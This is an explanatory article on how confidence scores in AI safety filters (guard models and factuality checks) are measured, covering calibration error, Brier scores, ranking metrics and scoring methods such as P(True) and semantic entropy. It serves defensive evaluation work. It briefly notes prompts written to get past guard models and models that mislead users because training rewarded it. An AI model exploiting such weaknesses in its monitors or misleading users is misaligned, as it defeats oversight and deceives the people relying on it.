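# Model confidence and correctness in AI safety filters

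## Confidence, correctness and how to compare them

A safety filter is software that decides which text may pass between an AI system and the people who use it. In many filters, a classifier or the language model itself gives a piece of text a confidence score, which the operator reads as the chance that some judgement about the text is right. The filter lets the text pass if the score falls on one side of a threshold, and otherwise blocks it or escalates it to a person or a stronger system.

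AI safety filters include harm filters, which look for text that breaks a safety policy, such as a threat or instructions for an attack, and factuality filters, which look for answers that are untrue or that their source does not support. The same arithmetic works for checking both. Most of it is older than modern neural networks and comes from weather forecasting, where by 1950 people had been arguing for half a century about how to grade a forecast.

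Take a harm filter in front of a chatbot. Its scoring part is a guard model, a language model that its developers trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe where the number comes from. The system puts the user's message, and the chatbot's reply if there is one, inside an instruction that asks for a verdict. The guard model computes a logit, a raw score with no fixed scale, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it could write next. The filter keeps only the logits $z$ of the verdict words and rescales them so that they sum to one:

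$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

If the logit for "unsafe" is 3 higher than the logit for "safe", a softmax over the two gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.95. If it is 1 higher, the probability is 0.73. An operator might pass every message below 0.3, block every message above 0.9 and send the rest to a reviewer. The filter would then block the message at 0.95 and send the one at 0.73 to the reviewer.

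The formula always gives a result between 0 and 1, but this does not guarantee that 95 of every 100 messages scored 0.95 are harmful. To find the actual proportion, someone has to count the harmful messages among those with that score.

### Three claims behind one number

An operator has to know what a score measures before counting anything. A score of 0.95 on a chatbot's reply could be the estimated probability that the reply is true, that it is harmful, or that a classifier labeled it correctly. People easily confuse these, partly because all three are called "confidence".

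Whether a reply is true is nearly independent of whether it is harmful. A reply that dates the Battle of Hastings to 1067 is false but harmless, while a working recipe for a nerve agent is harmful even though every line of it may be true. A factuality filter can correctly pass the recipe, and a harm filter can correctly pass the wrong date, so a high score from one filter does not remove the need for the other.

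Confusing the probability that a text is harmful with the probability that its label is right causes bookkeeping errors. Suppose a guard model puts the probability of "unsafe" at 0.03. The label is then "safe", and the confidence in that label is 0.97. One engineer logs a risk of 0.03 and another logs a confidence of 0.97. Both are correct, but a threshold of 0.9 means opposite things in the two logs. Published work also varies. Liu and colleagues define calibration on the confidence in the predicted label, while *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) defines its squared-error measure on the probability of "unsafe".

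Correctness also depends on the standard used to judge it. For a harm filter, the standard is a set of labels that people assigned under some policy, and policies differ. Liu and colleagues compared guard models only on the two-way choice between safe and unsafe, because the finer categories did not match across models and datasets. Lek and colleagues counted anything labeled harmful, toxic, policy-violating or refusal-requiring as "unsafe". A guard model that matches those merged labels 95% of the time may match one company's own policy less often. Correctness is similarly ambiguous for a factuality filter, because an answer can agree with its source and still be false if the source is wrong.

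### Calibration and discrimination

Once it is clear what claim a confidence score refers to, the score can be checked for calibration and discrimination, and it can have either without the other. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the outputs are right, so that 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right outputs above wrong ones, or harmful text above harmless text.

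The standard definition of calibration comes from the statistician A. P. Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events to which the forecaster gives a probability of 30% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. He also proved that a coherent Bayesian, roughly someone whose probabilities obey the rules of probability and who updates them on evidence, always expects to be well calibrated. Dawid thought this a problem for the theory of coherence. It also means that a forecaster's expectation of being calibrated is poor evidence of calibration, which has to be checked against the record of outcomes.

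Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, brought the idea to the networks of their day. In their notation a network returns a prediction $\hat{Y}$ and a confidence $\hat{P}$, and perfect calibration means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No real system achieves this, and no finite test could confirm it, because a continuous score almost never takes the same value twice. So in practice people group the scores into bins. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ intervals of equal width. For the predictions $B_m$ that fall into interval $m$, compute the share that is right, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by how many of the $n$ predictions each bin holds:

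$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, for high-risk uses where the worst case matters more than the average.

A reliability diagram plots the same quantities, accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. In Guo and colleagues' opening example, an old five-layer image classifier stays close to the diagonal, while a newer 110-layer one gets more images right but is overconfident, with an average confidence well above its accuracy. They note that the diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap might involve half the data or only three images. A histogram of the scores next to the diagram shows these counts.

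Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer. Model B assigns 0.95 to 800 answers, and 760 of those are right. It assigns 0.2 to the other 200, and 40 of those are right.

Both models are perfectly calibrated on this test. All of A's answers fall into one bin, with confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.8. B's answers fall into two bins, with accuracy 760/800 = 0.95 in the upper one and 40/200 = 0.2 in the lower. A appears as one point on the diagonal and B as two. Both have an ECE of zero, so ECE gives no basis for choosing between them.

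Yet A's score is useless to a filter because it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It gives only the overall share of right answers, 80%, which the operator already knew.

### The Brier score and its three parts

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, pointed out in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not establish that forecasts are useful. One also needs to know how often the forecaster forecasts each probability, and the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1.

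His proposal was to average the squared distance between each probability and what happened. In the form now usual for yes-or-no outcomes, with $p_i$ the confidence and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where lower is better and zero is perfect. Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. One of his examples is a run of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19. Repeating "30%" every time would have scored 0.42, and that is the best that any constant forecast could have done.

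Brier's main worry was that forecasters would play the scoring system and say something other than what they believed. The squared error removes the incentive. Suppose an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the reported confidence, and the other is smallest at $p = q$, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score. ECE protects much less against such misreporting, because anyone who knows a model's average accuracy can bring the ECE to zero by reporting that average as the confidence for every answer, as Model A does.

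On the 1,000 questions, Model A has a Brier score of $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$. For Model B the upper group contributes $0.8 \times 0.0475$ and the lower group $0.2 \times 0.16$, which makes 0.07. So the Brier score separates two models that ECE could not, and a decomposition shows why. Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, published it in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Let the model use $K$ distinct scores $p_k$, each on $n_k$ of the $N$ outputs, let $a_k$ be the accuracy at score $p_k$, and let $\bar{a}$ be the overall accuracy. Then

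$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - p_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and despite the name a *low* value is good. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each score departs from the overall accuracy, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right. Both models have an uncertainty of 0.16 and a reliability of zero. A's resolution is also zero, while B's is $0.8 \times 0.15^2 + 0.2 \times 0.6^2 = 0.09$, which accounts for the whole difference between their Brier scores.

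A third model, C, helps show what the reliability term adds. It sorts the answers into the same two groups as B but scores them 0.99 and 0.7. It is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.132 and a Brier score of 0.121. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that each of Murphy's terms is a difference between Brier scores, and the three models illustrate this. Replacing each of C's scores with the accuracy observed at that score gives Model B, and replacing them all with the overall accuracy gives Model A. C's reliability term is the drop in Brier score from the first replacement, 0.121 − 0.070 = 0.051. Its resolution is A's Brier score minus B's, 0.16 − 0.07 = 0.09. Its uncertainty is A's Brier score, 0.16.

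C is much easier to repair than A. The forecast researchers Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction after the fact can always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. An operator with enough checked answers could relabel C's 0.99 as 0.95 and its 0.7 as 0.2, or soften its scores with a one-number fix such as temperature scaling. Relabelling can't help A, because all of its answers carry the same label. A buyer choosing between A and C on ECE alone would wrongly pick A.

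Siegert warns that the overall average, which amounts to a constant guess, is often too easy to beat. He recommends comparing a forecast with whatever simple fallback would be used if the forecast were unavailable. For a harm filter, that might be a list of banned words.

### Ranking and the errors a threshold catches

The usual summary of discrimination alone is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Forecasters call the same curve the "relative operating characteristic". In the training session *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, Wilson groups it with discrimination and lists the reliability diagram separately.

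Every comparison between A's answers is a tie, so A has an AUROC of 0.5. B has 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores 0.95 and the wrong one 0.2 in 121,600 of these pairs, and another 36,800 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so B's AUROC is (121,600 + 18,400)/160,000 = 0.875. C has the same AUROC because its scores put the answers in the same order as B's, and AUROC depends only on that order.

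The ROC curve is closer to what an operator needs than the area under it. Each point on the curve corresponds to one threshold. The vertical axis shows recall, the share of wrong or harmful items that the filter catches, and the horizontal axis shows the false positive rate, the share of correct or harmless items that it wrongly flags. A deployed filter operates at one point on the curve, while the area averages over all of them, including thresholds that nobody would tolerate.

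Suppose Model D also gets 800 answers right. It ranks 600 of the right answers above all its other answers and mixes the remaining 200 at random with the 200 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.875, the same as B's. If the operator can accept flagging 5% of right answers, B catches 80% of the errors and D about 20%. If the operator can accept 25%, D catches all of them and B about 84%. Which model is better depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept, so a filter's test report should state recall at a fixed false positive rate chosen in advance.

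The Neyman–Pearson lemma provides a classical justification for fixing the false positive rate and then maximising recall, and Lek and colleagues invoke it for their guard model, LLaDA-Guard. If we knew exactly how probable a given text is among harmful texts and among harmless ones, flagging texts by the ratio of the two probabilities would catch at least as much harmful text as any other rule with the same false positive rate. LLaDA-Guard estimates both probabilities, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

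Now put a filter on the three models and withhold every answer that scores below 0.5.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.132 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.121 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.051 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Errors caught at a threshold of 0.5 | 0 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

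With A, the filter catches none of the 200 errors. Moving the threshold above 0.8 would withhold all of them, but also every right answer. With B, the filter catches 160 errors and withholds 40 right answers, for a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. With C, it catches nothing at a threshold of 0.5 but does as well as with B at 0.8. Because C is poorly calibrated, the operator cannot set the threshold by reading confidence scores as probabilities and has to find it by testing.

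The remaining 40 of B's errors pass the filter with a confidence of 0.95. This is what good calibration predicts, since 40 of every 800 answers at 0.95 should be wrong. Calibration is a property of the group and does not show which 40 answers are wrong. Even if the 0.95 is accurate, an operator who cannot accept one wrong answer in twenty needs a score that better separates correct answers from wrong ones, or some check other than the score.

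Calibration and ranking also diverge in real guard models. Lek and colleagues tested thirteen, five of which are shown here. They measured ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), where precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The last column is negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Higher is better for AUPRC, and lower is better for the other measures.

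| Guard model | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9406 | 0.1384 | 0.1129 | 0.4833 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.9266 | 0.0875 | 0.0845 | 0.3256 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.9058 | 0.1263 | 0.1040 | 0.5017 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.8734 | 0.0951 | 0.0984 | 0.4737 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.8405 | 0.1274 | 0.1265 | 1.6865 |

The AUPRC figures are averages over six benchmarks, and the other figures are averages over seven. Qwen3Guard ranks examples best of all thirteen models but has the worst ECE of these five. Llama Guard 3 is clearly worse at ranking examples but has a much lower ECE. LLaDA-Guard comes first on all three calibration measures, though its own developers ran the comparison.

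Liu and colleagues report an even starker case. On prompts that attackers had written to get past safety measures, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Overconfidence alone cannot explain this ECE. An F1 score of 92.8% on the harmful class implies that at least 86% of the labels were right, so the error rate was at most 14%. If a model is only ever overconfident, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate, because confidence stops at 100%. Either WildGuard was badly underconfident on many of these prompts, or the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The comparison by Lek and colleagues is therefore safer evidence that a model can label prompts well and still give poor probabilities.

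### Where a low ECE misleads

Liu and colleagues treat an average ECE above 10% as poor calibration, which they describe as the typical view. ECE depends partly on the test as well as the model, and rules of thumb like this don't account for that.

The first thing to check about an expected calibration error (ECE) is how the answers were binned, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. Suppose a model scores 100 answers at 0.6 and gets 80 of them right, then scores another 100 at 0.8 and gets 60 right. It is more confident in the group where it is less accurate. With ten bins, the two groups are measured separately and the ECE is 0.2. With two bins, split at 0.5, all 200 answers fall in the same bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero.

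Narrow bins have the opposite fault of exaggerating miscalibration, because they hold few cases. If a perfectly calibrated model scores ten answers at 0.8, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about ten percentage points on average, by chance alone. With 1,000 answers, it will differ by about one point. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance errors don't cancel, and a small test set makes a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. In the extreme case, where every answer has its own bin, differences in the sixth decimal place of Model A's scores would raise its ECE from zero to 0.32, even though the model would be practically unchanged.

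The Brier decomposition has the same problem. Siegert warns that when the number of distinct scores approaches the number of cases, each score gets an "observed accuracy" of 0 or 1 from a single case, so even a worthless model appears to have perfect resolution. Binning the scores first avoids this, but then the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. The Brier score itself needs no bins, which is a good reason to report it alongside ECE.

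*VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibrating deep networks, points to cumulative calibration errors as a way to avoid choosing a bin width. To compute them, one sorts the outputs by score and tracks the running total of the differences between outcome and confidence. A more modest precaution is to repeat the measurement with other metrics. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) checks its results against several variants of ECE as well as the Brier score and NLL. It also includes reliability diagrams, which show calibration across the whole range of confidence, whereas ECE reduces it to one number. If the ranking of two models changes with the number of bins, the difference between them is probably too small to act on.

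Errors can also cancel out when a guard model's calibration is measured using its confidence in the label instead of its probability of harm. Suppose a guard model gives 100 messages a 0.9 probability of being harmful, and 80 of them are. It gives another 100 a probability of 0.1, and none of them are. The model overstates the probability of harm by 0.1 in both groups. The usual calculation misses this because it uses confidence in the label, which is 0.9 for every message. Both groups therefore land in the same bin, where 180 of 200 labels are right, and the ECE is zero.

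Averaging over different kinds of input is a bigger problem in practice. If 100 of Model A's 1,000 answers at 0.8 were about drug doses, and it got 20 of those and 780 of the other 900 right, its ECE would still be zero, but its confidence would overstate its accuracy on doses by 60 percentage points. Lek and colleagues measured Qwen3Guard 8B's ECE at 0.032 on one set of chatbot replies and 0.269 on a set of user prompts from OpenAI's moderation work. Its average ECE of 0.138 doesn't describe either result well. An operator should compute ECE separately for each kind of traffic that matters, although the estimates for smaller groups will be noisy.

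ECE also does not measure how the errors are spread. In the table of guard models, NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, 0.126 and 0.127, but Llama Guard 4's NLL is more than three times as high. NLL rises steeply with confidence in the wrong label, from a loss of 0.9 at a confidence of 0.6 to 4.6 at 0.99. More of Llama Guard 4's mistakes are therefore probably nearly certain ones, which no sensible threshold will send to a reviewer. Lek and colleagues measure such cases directly, as the share of all examples that a model gets wrong with a confidence above 90%. This measure is useful, but it can mislead in comparisons because a model that is never that confident scores zero however often it is wrong. Model A would score zero and Model B 4%, although B is the better model.

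The last problem is that accuracy can mislead when the event being forecast is rare. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts how the meteorologist J. P. Finley reported in 1884 that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts were correct. The figure included correct forecasts of "no tornado", and since most places have no tornado on most days, someone who never forecast one would also have done very well.

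Harmful text is similarly rare. Suppose that 0.1% of a chatbot's traffic is harmful, or 1,000 messages in a million. A classifier that labels every message "safe" with 99.9% confidence has an accuracy of 99.9%, an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.001, but it catches none of the harmful messages. A guard model that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages, with 100% confidence in every answer, has a Brier score of 0.010, which is ten times worse. Because harm is so rare, fewer than one in ten of the guard model's flags is correct, yet its ECE is only about 0.01. Both measures rank the constant classifier above the guard model. Recall at a false positive rate of 1% ranks them correctly, since it is 90% for the guard model and no better than random flagging for the constant classifier.

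## Choosing which score to read

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC evaluate a confidence score that the operator has already chosen. For a language model, the operator can read the probabilities of the tokens it writes, ask it to judge or grade its own answer, compare several of its answers to the same question, or train a small classifier on its internal activations. These scores can differ for the same answer because they measure different things, and none of them measures whether the answer is true.

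### The probability of the answer's own words

A language model gives every token a probability in light of the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is the product

$$c(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This score requires no extra computation, since the model already computes these probabilities to write the answer. The operator needs to see them, so the score can't be used with services that return only text.

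The product of the token probabilities measures how likely the model was to write that exact string, but a correct answer can usually be worded in many ways. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Suppose a model always names Washington but splits its probability among three wordings, at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Its most likely wording scores only 0.40. Another model splits its probability between Washington and Adams, at 0.60 and 0.40, and uses only one wording for each. Its most likely answer scores 0.60, although the model is much less certain who the first president was.

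Long answers also score low simply because they are long. Five tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a score of 0.77, and twenty give 0.36. The usual remedy is length normalization, which averages the log-probabilities instead of adding them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found that it helped in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but they concede that it has little theoretical justification. The result is a typical probability per token and isn't the probability of any event.

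The wording problem disappears if the model can only choose from a list. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave their models multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so each answer was a single token. Their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of these tests. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, and the models chose that option too rarely. The probabilities seem to reflect how the listed options compare with one another more than whether any of them is right. A factuality filter built on multiple choice therefore needs testing on questions whose correct answer isn't listed.

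### The probability of a label

A guard model's verdict is also a choice from a short list. The rescaling behind $p(\text{unsafe})$ works for any such list of labels, and it can make a large difference. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared raw and rescaled probabilities on seven tasks. In some the model chose a label, and in others it graded its own answer with "Yes" or "No". For Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, rescaling raised the average AUROC from 0.54 to 0.75. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the raw probability ranked answers slightly worse than chance. For GLM-4-9B, the average barely changed, from 0.791 to 0.792. An operator cannot know in advance how much rescaling will help, but it takes almost no computation.

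A smaller problem is that "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space can be different tokens. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes a family of guard models from IBM, adds up the probabilities of all the variants among the most likely tokens before rescaling. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.20 and "No" 0.25, reading only the capitalized words gives a risk of 0.67, while adding the variants gives 0.74. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would block the message only in the second case.

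Rescaling also discards the total probability the model assigned to the labels. If "unsafe" has 0.019, "safe" has 0.001 and unrelated tokens share the remaining 0.98, the rescaled score for "unsafe" is 0.95, even though the model was very likely to write something else. This can happen when a long or strange input keeps the model from following the instruction to give a verdict. It is worth logging the labels' total probability next to the score and treating a low total as a failed check.

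Even a carefully read score measures how strongly the text leads the guard model to write "unsafe", which is not quite the same as how harmful the text is. Liu and colleagues showed this by giving guard models inputs with almost no content. Many of the models confidently predicted "safe" for a single space, and many confidently predicted "unsafe" for the word "unsafe" alone, which is harmless without context. Part of the score evidently comes from associations between words and labels.

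Reading the score carefully does not make it calibrated. Lek and colleagues measured an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.258 for the 2-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian 3.0. Larger models are not always better calibrated. For ShieldGemma, a family of guard models from Google, they found an ECE of 0.198 at 2 billion parameters, 0.119 at 9 billion and 0.161 at 27 billion.

### The model's verdict on its own answer

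Open-ended answers have no short list of labels, so P(True) uses a follow-up question that does. After the model answers, the system puts the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, asks the model whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "True". In Kadavath and colleagues' version, the options are lettered, so the system reads the probability of "A", the letter for "True".

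Xie and colleagues use a simpler prompt that asks whether the answer is correct and allows only "Yes" or "No". Their score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The method requires access to token probabilities and one more pass through the model to produce a single token. Xie and colleagues retrieve the 20 most likely tokens and treat any label outside them as having a probability of zero. A filter that copies this method should handle two cases this creates. If only "No" is outside the top 20, the confidence is exactly 1, and if both labels are, the formula divides zero by zero.

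Another version, which takes more compute, shows the model several of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them is correct. Kadavath and colleagues used five samples and found that this helped a lot with short answers but less with long ones, such as computer programs.

P(True) avoids the wording problem, since "Washington" and "George Washington" can both get a high score. But the score comes from the same network that wrote the answer, so a false belief that produced a wrong answer may well lead the network to score that answer highly too. Kadavath and colleagues found that models had more trouble judging their own samples than judging answers from smaller models. They suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, and they note that a model usually has no explicit way to tell its own text from text someone else supplied.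 The next section covers how accurate P(True) is in tests despite these problems.

Asking a model whether a reply is true doesn't work for a harm filter, because an accurate nerve-agent recipe is still harmful. If the operator instead asks whether the reply is harmful, the model is acting as a guard model, and its score has the same strengths and faults as a label probability.

### Stated confidence and the effect of the format

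The easiest score to obtain is one the model writes out, such as "90%" or "4 out of 5", because it takes a few tokens and works with any service that returns text.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, object that this number is only more generated text. They say the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often people are right when they do. The paper is a position paper, and all three work for a company that promotes another kind of model, but their description of the mechanism is hard to dispute. The model writes "90%" because "90%" is a likely continuation of the prompt. The number may still correlate with correctness, but the mechanism doesn't ensure this, so it has to be tested in each case.

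If stated confidence is text, its value should depend on how one asks for it. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested this by giving 450 short logic puzzles to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a typical puzzle, someone has hidden a stamp in a yellow, white or black case, and the question is whether it is in the yellow one. In 150 puzzles, the clues rule out both other cases, so the answer is certain. In the other 300, they rule out only one, so the model ought to express uncertainty.

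The researchers posed the same puzzles in three formats:

| Format | What counted as uncertain | Wrongly certain, in the uncertain puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence about the stamp | Words such as "might" or "could" | 14% |
| Answer, or write "I don't know" | Writing "I don't know" | 27% |
| Give a confidence from 1 to 5 | Any score below 5 | 80% |

The model consistently expressed certainty when the clues settled the answer, so nearly all of its mistakes were on the uncertain puzzles. The numeric scoring was lenient, counting even a 4 out of 5 as uncertain, but the model still wrote 5 in 241 of the 300 cases.

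Two details of the design limit the comparison. The 14% excludes 61 replies in which the model listed all the possibilities or repeated the clues, and including them lowers the share of flatly certain replies to 11%. More seriously, the numeric prompt asked how confident the model was about "the answer" without stating one, and the model had to write the number first. A 5 could in principle mean full confidence that the clues do not settle the question. Some of the gap between 27% and 80% may therefore come from the ambiguous prompt, and one that stated the answer to be graded might do better. The results also cover only one small model on one kind of puzzle, and Mazzaccara and colleagues cite evidence that larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduce overconfidence.

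The interpretability part of the study gives some reason to think that the numeric format really is worse. The researchers identified 20 internal features, patterns of activation that pushed the model towards words like "might", and amplified them in cases where the model had been wrongly certain. With the features at three times their normal strength, 30 of the 82 errors in the "I don't know" format became abstentions. In the numeric format, the score fell below 5 for only one of the 241 errors, so the features that drove hedging in words had almost no influence on the number.

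The model's performance also varied by language. In the sentence format, it handled about 86% of the uncertain puzzles correctly in English, 64% in Chinese and 44% in Italian. An operator who tests stated confidence with English prompts therefore learns little about how it will perform with Italian ones, and needs to test again after any change to the wording of the request.

A filter can also ask a model for a grade but use the probabilities of the digits instead of the digit the model writes. *SelfGrader* (2026) asks a guard model to grade how malicious a user's message is, then computes a score from the logits of the number tokens at the first position. This keeps information that a written grade discards, such as whether 3 was only slightly more probable than 8. The method requires access to the logits, and it helps only if the model spreads its probability over several grades. In the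 errors that Mazzaccara and colleagues reported, the token "5" had an average probability of 0.95, so the probabilities of the other grades could add little information.

### Agreement among repeated answers

One can ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers match, instead of asking it how sure it is. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a protein variant called KRAS G12C. When asked for the drug's target, one model sometimes gave the correct variant and sometimes "G12D", even though only the random seed had changed. The researchers call answers that are both wrong and arbitrary in this way confabulations.

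Comparing the answers as strings would bring back the problem of wording, so they compare meanings. Their score, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, at a setting that preserves the model's normal randomness.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgement.
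3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale them to sum to one, and compute the entropy over the groups $m$:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{m} P(m \mid x)\,\ln P(m \mid x)$$

If the service doesn't return token probabilities, an operator can use a "discrete" variant, which performed about as well and is calculated from the share of answers in each group. If six of ten answers are G12C and four are G12D, the discrete entropy is $-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) = 0.67$. It is zero if all ten answers have the same meaning, even if worded differently, and $\ln 10 = 2.30$ if all ten differ in meaning. An operator can rank answers by these values right away, but they are not probabilities, and converting them into a chance of error would require checked examples.

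Agreement requires the most computation of these scores. The system has to generate ten extra answers and compare each one with a member of every existing group, checking entailment in both directions. That takes 18 entailment checks if all ten agree and up to 90 if none do. Long replies require even more computation. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim might answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

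Researchers tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six open models. Its average AUROC for predicting which answers were wrong was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over strings and 0.698 for a version of P(True). The test somewhat favoured semantic entropy. The models date from 2023, and the researchers withheld the source passages that came with some of the questions because the models made too few errors with them. The figures therefore apply more to a chatbot answering from memory than to one answering from retrieved documents.

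Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address answers that are consistently wrong because the training data were wrong, as with common misconceptions. Nor does it address systematic failures of reasoning, or models that mislead the user because training rewarded it. They conclude that the method cannot guarantee factuality and that these failures need separate treatment. The method measures how consistent a model's answers are, so a model that repeats a popular myth ten times out of ten has an entropy of zero, as it would if the myth were true.

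The method can also wrongly predict a confabulation. In one case, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate groups and predicted a confabulation. The operator must judge how finely to divide meanings when choosing the entailment model and its prompt.

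Variants that need less computation skip the entailment checks. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a framework for detecting hallucinations, counts how often each word of a reply or its near-synonyms appear across the sampled replies and treats rare words as suspicious. This method is fast and easy to inspect, but because it only compares words, it can miss contradictions between replies that share almost all of their words.

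Agreement among a chatbot's sampled answers is of little use to a harm filter, because a chatbot can consistently give harmful answers, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent. Sampling a guard model's one-word verdict many times adds nothing either, because the share of "unsafe" verdicts only approximates the label probability that a single pass already provides. Repeated sampling can help if the guard model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, since the reasoning may differ between runs.

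### Trained heads and probes

The remaining option is to train a score for the purpose. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. A head is a similar component attached to the model, and the developer may train the rest of the model along with it.

Kadavath and colleagues trained a head to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and marked them automatically against a reference answer. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". The head learned to predict the proportion of correct answers from the question alone.

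P(IK) therefore depends on the question and the model, not on any particular answer. In this example, all 30 answers get the same score of about 0.67, including the 10 wrong ones. A filter can use P(IK) to decide whether to let the model answer or whether to look up a source first, but not to pick out the wrong answers. P(IK) can also be high when the model is only guessing. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that names numbers in that range at random will be right about three times in four.

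*ProbGuard* (2026) applies much the same idea to harm. Its developers took the first few tokens of a reply, let the chatbot finish it many times, and used the share of unsafe endings as the training target. The trained score uses the first ten steps of writing to predict how likely the reply is to turn unsafe, so the system can stop it early. It requires only the chatbot's output probabilities, not its internal activations. The developers report an average Brier score about 80% lower than the best alternative they tested. As with P(IK), two replies that begin identically get the same score even if only one turns unsafe, so a filter that must judge finished replies needs another score as well.

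Probes and heads take little compute to run because they mostly reuse computation the model has already done, and operators can put them at the front of a larger system. Most of the effort goes into training, which usually requires the model's weights or activations, along with labeled examples. The score can only be as good as those labels. Kadavath and colleagues marked trivia answers by comparing strings, so a correct answer in an unexpected form would have counted as an error. A probe for harm likewise learns whatever policy the labelers followed.

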